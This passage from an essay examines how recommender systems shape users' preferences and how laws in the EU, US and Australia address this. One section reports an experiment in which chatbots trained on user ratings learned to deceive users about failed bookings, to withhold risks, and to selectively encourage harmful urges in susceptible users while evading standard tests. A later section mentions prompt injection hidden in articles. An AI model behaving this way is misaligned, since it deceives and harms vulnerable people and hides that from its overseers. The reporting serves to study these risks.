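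Franklin and colleagues argue that even the appeal to reflective preferences depends on meta-preferences, because some people feel that their real preferences emerge when they are emotional. They also draw on the view that hidden influence is wrong because it leaves someone unable to understand why she wants what she wants. But they say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

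Carroll and colleagues say more cautiously that it may be useful to let people evaluate the change itself. The simplest way would be to penalize the system for changing what a user wants, but a fixed penalty fails once a longer series of videos gains more than the penalty. A penalty of 150 would protect Bob from a series of three conspiracy videos, which gains 100, but not from a series of four, which gains 200.

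Kanwal and Tran treat meta-preferences as limits instead. A system may pursue a person's well-being only within those limits, no matter how much it could gain by exceeding them. One limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals and values, and another limits how much she would regret the outcome at the end.

Neither limit is enough alone. An app could reduce the conflict between how Karim spends his evenings and how he plans to spend them by getting him to stop wanting documentaries. Bob would have no regrets once he was converted. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and much of the protection would have to come from these.

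The system would also need information about why someone's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences can be unstable over time, and suggests that some people form their preferences while making decisions. In that case their later answers deserve more weight, but not if the change came from pressure or was only noise. Edelman and colleagues point out that rankings of options can't show which of these happened, because they leave out people's reasons.

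An app that changes Omar's tastes might also change whether he wants them changed. It would be safer to ask him whether he wants this before the app starts introducing jazz, and again after he has spent a week away from the app. His earlier answers would then have some influence over how his tastes develop, but they wouldn't restrict what he may listen to.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

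Chatbots can change people too, and companies can train them directly on whether users liked a reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where this might lead by repeatedly retraining a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The small model already had safety training.

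In one setting, users told the chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A third setting was closer to preference shift. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience that could improve their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it.

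The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting susceptible, while the other 98% gave better ratings to sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate replies. This earned the most approval because each group got the replies it rated highly. It also made the harm hard to find, since a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with susceptible users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

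Adding ordinary safety training did little to stop the harmful replies, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on those tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

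Williams and colleagues had no real users in their study, and their models were small even for 2024. They argue that the result still matters if even a few real people would reward harmful replies. Paid raters also make mistakes, but a chatbot usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Many users noticed the flattery and complained, which is much less likely when a chatbot behaves badly with only one user in fifty.

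## What would keep a platform from exploiting the weaknesses it has learned?

The chatbot in that experiment learned to recognise susceptible people without being told to look for them. A company that wanted to protect these people would also have to recognise them, so the same estimate of how easily each user gives in can be used to protect users or to exploit them.

Suppose 1,000 people use a video app and 100 of them give in as easily as Beth. The company could send everyone a notification with a cat video at eleven at night. People like Beth would open it and stay for 40 minutes. The other 900 would find it annoying and each spend 10 minutes less on the app that week. Notifying everyone would gain 4,000 minutes and lose 9,000, so a company that wants viewing time but can't tell its users apart sends nothing. If it can identify the 100 people like Beth, it can notify only them and gain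 the 4,000 minutes without losing any. A company that wants Beth to sleep can use the same information to make sure those 100 people never get such a notification.

A company needs to know less about a user to exploit her than to protect her. It can keep Beth watching if it can predict that she'll tap, and a model trained on clicks can do that without an explicit estimate of her self-control. To protect her, the company has to find out whether she wanted to spend those 40 minutes watching, which it can't tell from viewing records. A ban on estimating self-control could therefore hinder companies that try to protect users more than companies that exploit them.

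Protecting users also requires more intimate data. The recommender that Anwar and colleagues propose works best if the company knows what people do when they close the app, so it might have to ask Beth about her evenings and record that she gambles. A casino or a lender would pay for that record. Keeping it on her phone instead of the company's servers would protect it from outsiders, but the app could still use it. Putting light videos one tap away for everybody wouldn't require this data.

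### When a better model makes things worse

A platform can harm users because it misunderstands them or because it profits from their weaknesses. The party host who refilled the bowl of chips would have moved it away if he had understood his guest better. But if he were selling the chips, knowing that she couldn't resist them would give him a reason to move the bowl closer.

In the session model by Kleinberg and colleagues, Luis and Beth each watch ten videos per session and gain nothing once the app's moreishness, p, reaches 5/6 for them. If the company makes its feed more moreish for everyone at once, Beth leaves when she passes that point, while Luis still benefits. The risk of losing users like Beth gives the company a reason to stop, which also protects Luis. With a perfect model of each user, the company could keep both just short of 5/6, where they would watch about 20 videos between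 them and get almost nothing of value from the app.

How a company responds to bad news can help distinguish the two causes. Suppose it asks some users how long they meant to stay and learns that its latest change added only unwanted viewing. If it had merely misread its users, it would withdraw the change.

### Does it pay to treat users well?

Most social media companies sell advertising, so they earn more when people watch more. An expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) says that directing and capturing attention is core to Meta's business model.

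But a company also loses money when users leave. Suppose each video earns the app one cent and Beth opens it once a day. Her nine videos per session bring in $2.70 a month, while the six she would watch on a less tempting feed would bring in $1.80. If 3% of users like her quit each month, the company can expect to earn $2.70/0.03 = $90 from each before they leave. The less tempting feed earns more only if fewer than 2% quit each month.

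The incentive to retain users therefore protects people who leave when an app is bad for them, but it does little for those who stay out of habit or for the students who used TikTok because everyone else did. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's viewing may also not wait to see who quits.

Subscriptions remove a platform's direct reward for longer sessions, and there is some evidence that people would pay more for a service that follows their ideals or gives them control. But people are less likely to cancel a service they use out of habit, so a subscription company still has a reason to encourage habits.

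A company has more to lose from restraining itself when its rivals don't, because users who reach a limit on one app can open another. In August 2026, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general of US states and territories who had accused it of harming children, which it denied. About $5 billion of the $17.1 billion settlement depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap taking on similar obligations, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. If they do, Meta must also tighten its own limits on teenagers' use. Meta wrote to YouTube and TikTok that it could not protect teenagers alone. A former employee told Bansal and Hendrix that these terms could give Meta leverage over its competitors. Both may be true, since a rule that binds every company would let Meta restrict teenagers' use without putting itself at a disadvantage.

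### What the law reaches

Laws can change these incentives, but most existing ones regulate what platforms disclose, which settings they offer and what minors see. They seldom affect what the ranking formula maximises.

| Measure | Stage in December 2026 | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on disclosure, deceptive design and a feed without profiling | In force | Disclosure and settings only |
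| EU duty to reduce serious risks | In force; findings against TikTok and Meta are preliminary | Could reach the objective |
| EU ban on AI that exploits vulnerabilities | In force | Could rule out some uses, but few involving ordinary lapses |
| New York and California laws on minors' feeds | Enacted in 2024 | No personalised feed without a parent's consent |
| Meta's settlement | Announced in August 2026 | An optional chronological feed for teenagers |
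| Australia's Digital Duty of Care | Passed in November 2026 | A choice of feed, plus a broader duty of safety |

#### The European Union

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use, why those criteria matter and how users can change them. It forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Karim's video app could meet the disclosure and profiling rules and still maximise viewing time in its main feed, as long as it explained the formula and offered a second feed without profiling.

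*A Right to Constructive Optimization* criticises this approach and argues that the largest platforms should be required to respect people's interests when choosing what to optimise. It names self-determination and self-development as values that recommenders should promote. Such a right would cover the ranking objective, but judges would have to decide whether documentaries contribute more to Karim's self-development than dog videos.

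The act also contains a duty that comes closer to ranking. The largest platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to mental well-being, and reduce them, if necessary by adapting their recommenders. The European Commission, which enforces this duty, issued three sets of findings in 2026:

- In February, it found that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the company could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent's global turnover.
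- In July, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026).
- On November 6, it turned to TikTok's recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

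The November case comes closest to the ranking objective, because it describes how a system that learns from engagement ordinarily works. But all three findings are preliminary, and TikTok disputes those against it. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that enforcement is slow because regulators have to prove a breach without first setting clear standards. Dittmer wants companies to prove that they meet binding standards, including one that feeds be based on preferences users have expressly signalled. The EU could set such standards in two planned laws, the EU Kids Act and the Digital Fairness Act.

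Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A recommender that pushed gambling videos at people deep in debt might be banned. Beth is an adult who watches four more videos than she wanted, so the ban almost certainly doesn't cover her lapses, although harm that builds up over time can count.

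A companion ban protects people whatever their age or situation, but only against techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Putting a tempting video first doesn't easily fit that description. Sending a late-night notification only to people the company knows can't resist it comes closer, if it leads to significant harm.

#### The United States

In 2024, New York and California passed laws that forbid platforms from basing a minor's feed on information about that minor without a parent's consent. New York's law cannot take effect without detailed rules, which the attorney general proposed in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law. Until January 2027, California's law covers only users whom companies know to be minors. From then on, companies must determine whether users are minors. These laws change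 the feed more than a disclosure rule does, but they restrict only the data behind it, so a platform could still rank a teenager's feed by what keeps teenagers in general watching.

Meta's settlement limits teenagers' daily and night-time use of Instagram and Facebook but leaves the algorithmic feed "largely untouched", according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*. Meta must remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological feed. The institute notes that some of Meta's optional safety tools had adoption rates below 2%, and that years of offering a chronological feed in Europe have produced no measurable evidence of better well-being among young people. The time limits are more promising, since Meta earns nothing extra from a more tempting feed once a teenager has reached the limit. As of late August, the settlement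 still needed a judge's approval (Fortune, 2026).

The settlement also requires Meta to distinguish between children, teenagers and adults. Lawfare objects that this means collecting information about every user, which threatens people's ability to use the internet anonymously. Protecting teenagers this way would therefore reduce adults' privacy.

Lawsuits can target any harmful part of a platform's design, without a regulator having to specify what a feed should maximise. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded one plaintiff almost $6 million, according to QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026). Thousands of other cases are pending. Large awards could make exploitation unprofitable, but an adult who only loses an hour's sleep watching videos is unlikely to win one.

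#### Australia

Australia's parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care law on November 25, 2026. When the government published the draft in September, the Prime Minister announced in *My Feed, My Way* (2026) that social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations. People in Europe have a similar right, but platforms don't have to prompt them about it, according to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*.

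A prompt should help people who never open their settings. But in a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people across six countries, only about a fifth wanted to turn personalised recommendations off (eNCA, *Amusing or addictive?*, 2026). The prompt's timing will matter too, since Karim might answer differently on a Sunday afternoon than halfway through a dog video.

An expert in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* points out that opting out doesn't stop a platform from profiling its users. An app that no longer uses what it knows about Beth to rank her feed might still use it to time her notifications. The expert also wants the safer setting to be the default and wants limits on what ranking systems may optimize for.

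The draft was much stricter for children. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) presumed that certain features have "negative behavioural impacts", including endless feeds and any feature that selects material using information tied to a user's account. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) concluded that platforms would have to remove such features for under-16s, but that the features were out of scope for adults. The definition leaves little room for a better recommender, because it would cover a feed built from a teenager's own considered requests as well as one that maximised viewing time.

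Before passing the law, parliament raised the maximum fine to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). People can also sue for damages, and companies must cover "addictive tools" in their annual risk assessments, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). Under the draft, the duty would begin a year after royal assent. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, calls the law a blank cheque for censorship and has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The censorship objection is stronger against the duty to protect people from harmful material than against letting them choose a feed.

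#### A limit on the objective

A regulator could limit what platforms optimize their rankings for without deciding what is good for Beth or Karim. Companies already test changes on some of their users. The regulator could require them to ask a sample of those users how long they had meant to stay, and to withdraw a change if most of the extra viewing it caused was unintended. The change that lengthened Luis's sessions from 6 videos to 6.5 would fail this test, because he wanted none of the extra viewing.

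Someone outside the company would have to check the surveys, since the company could word the questions to get the answers it wanted. Meta's settlement is a partial precedent. It provides for an independent auditor with access to raw data and internal documents, but the public will see only summaries of the auditor's work.

### An agent that works for the user

Another approach is to take the ranking away from the platform. In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue that current recommenders damage the information environment through surveillance, concentrated power and a loss of user agency. They propose using language-model agents instead, which could match content to people's preferences while better respecting their privacy and autonomy.

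Nina, for example, could tell such an agent what she wants from the news. The agent would collect articles from her news app and other sites, read them and show her a selection. Compass has to influence YouTube's recommender by sending it likes and views, but Nina's agent would choose the articles itself. If it collected many more articles than she read, the news app would also learn less about her.

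The agent would need access to the articles, and a company that makes its money from advertising has good reason to refuse access. Reading everything would also take a lot of computing power. X's system considers a few thousand posts for each request, so an agent would probably need a simpler search to narrow them down first. If the platform supplied that search, it would regain some control over what Nina sees. Writers could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in their articles that tell the agent to recommend them.

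Nina's agent might learn more about her weaknesses than any platform does, because she would confide in it and use it on many sites. If the company behind it sold advertising or took commissions, it would have the same incentive to exploit her. Even without that incentive, training the agent on her approval could cause harm, as it did with the chatbot that encouraged susceptible users. Beth's agent would also need a rule for whether to obey if she asked for cat videos at midnight. She could set that rule herself on a Sunday afternoon by telling the agent to ignore such requests after eleven.

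An agent is easier to replace than a platform. A student who leaves TikTok loses touch with what her friends are watching, but she could replace her agent and still see the same videos. If she could take her instructions to a new agent, agents would have to compete on how well they served her. That competition would protect her only if she could tell when an agent was serving her badly, and someone like Beth might well prefer an agent that gives in to her.
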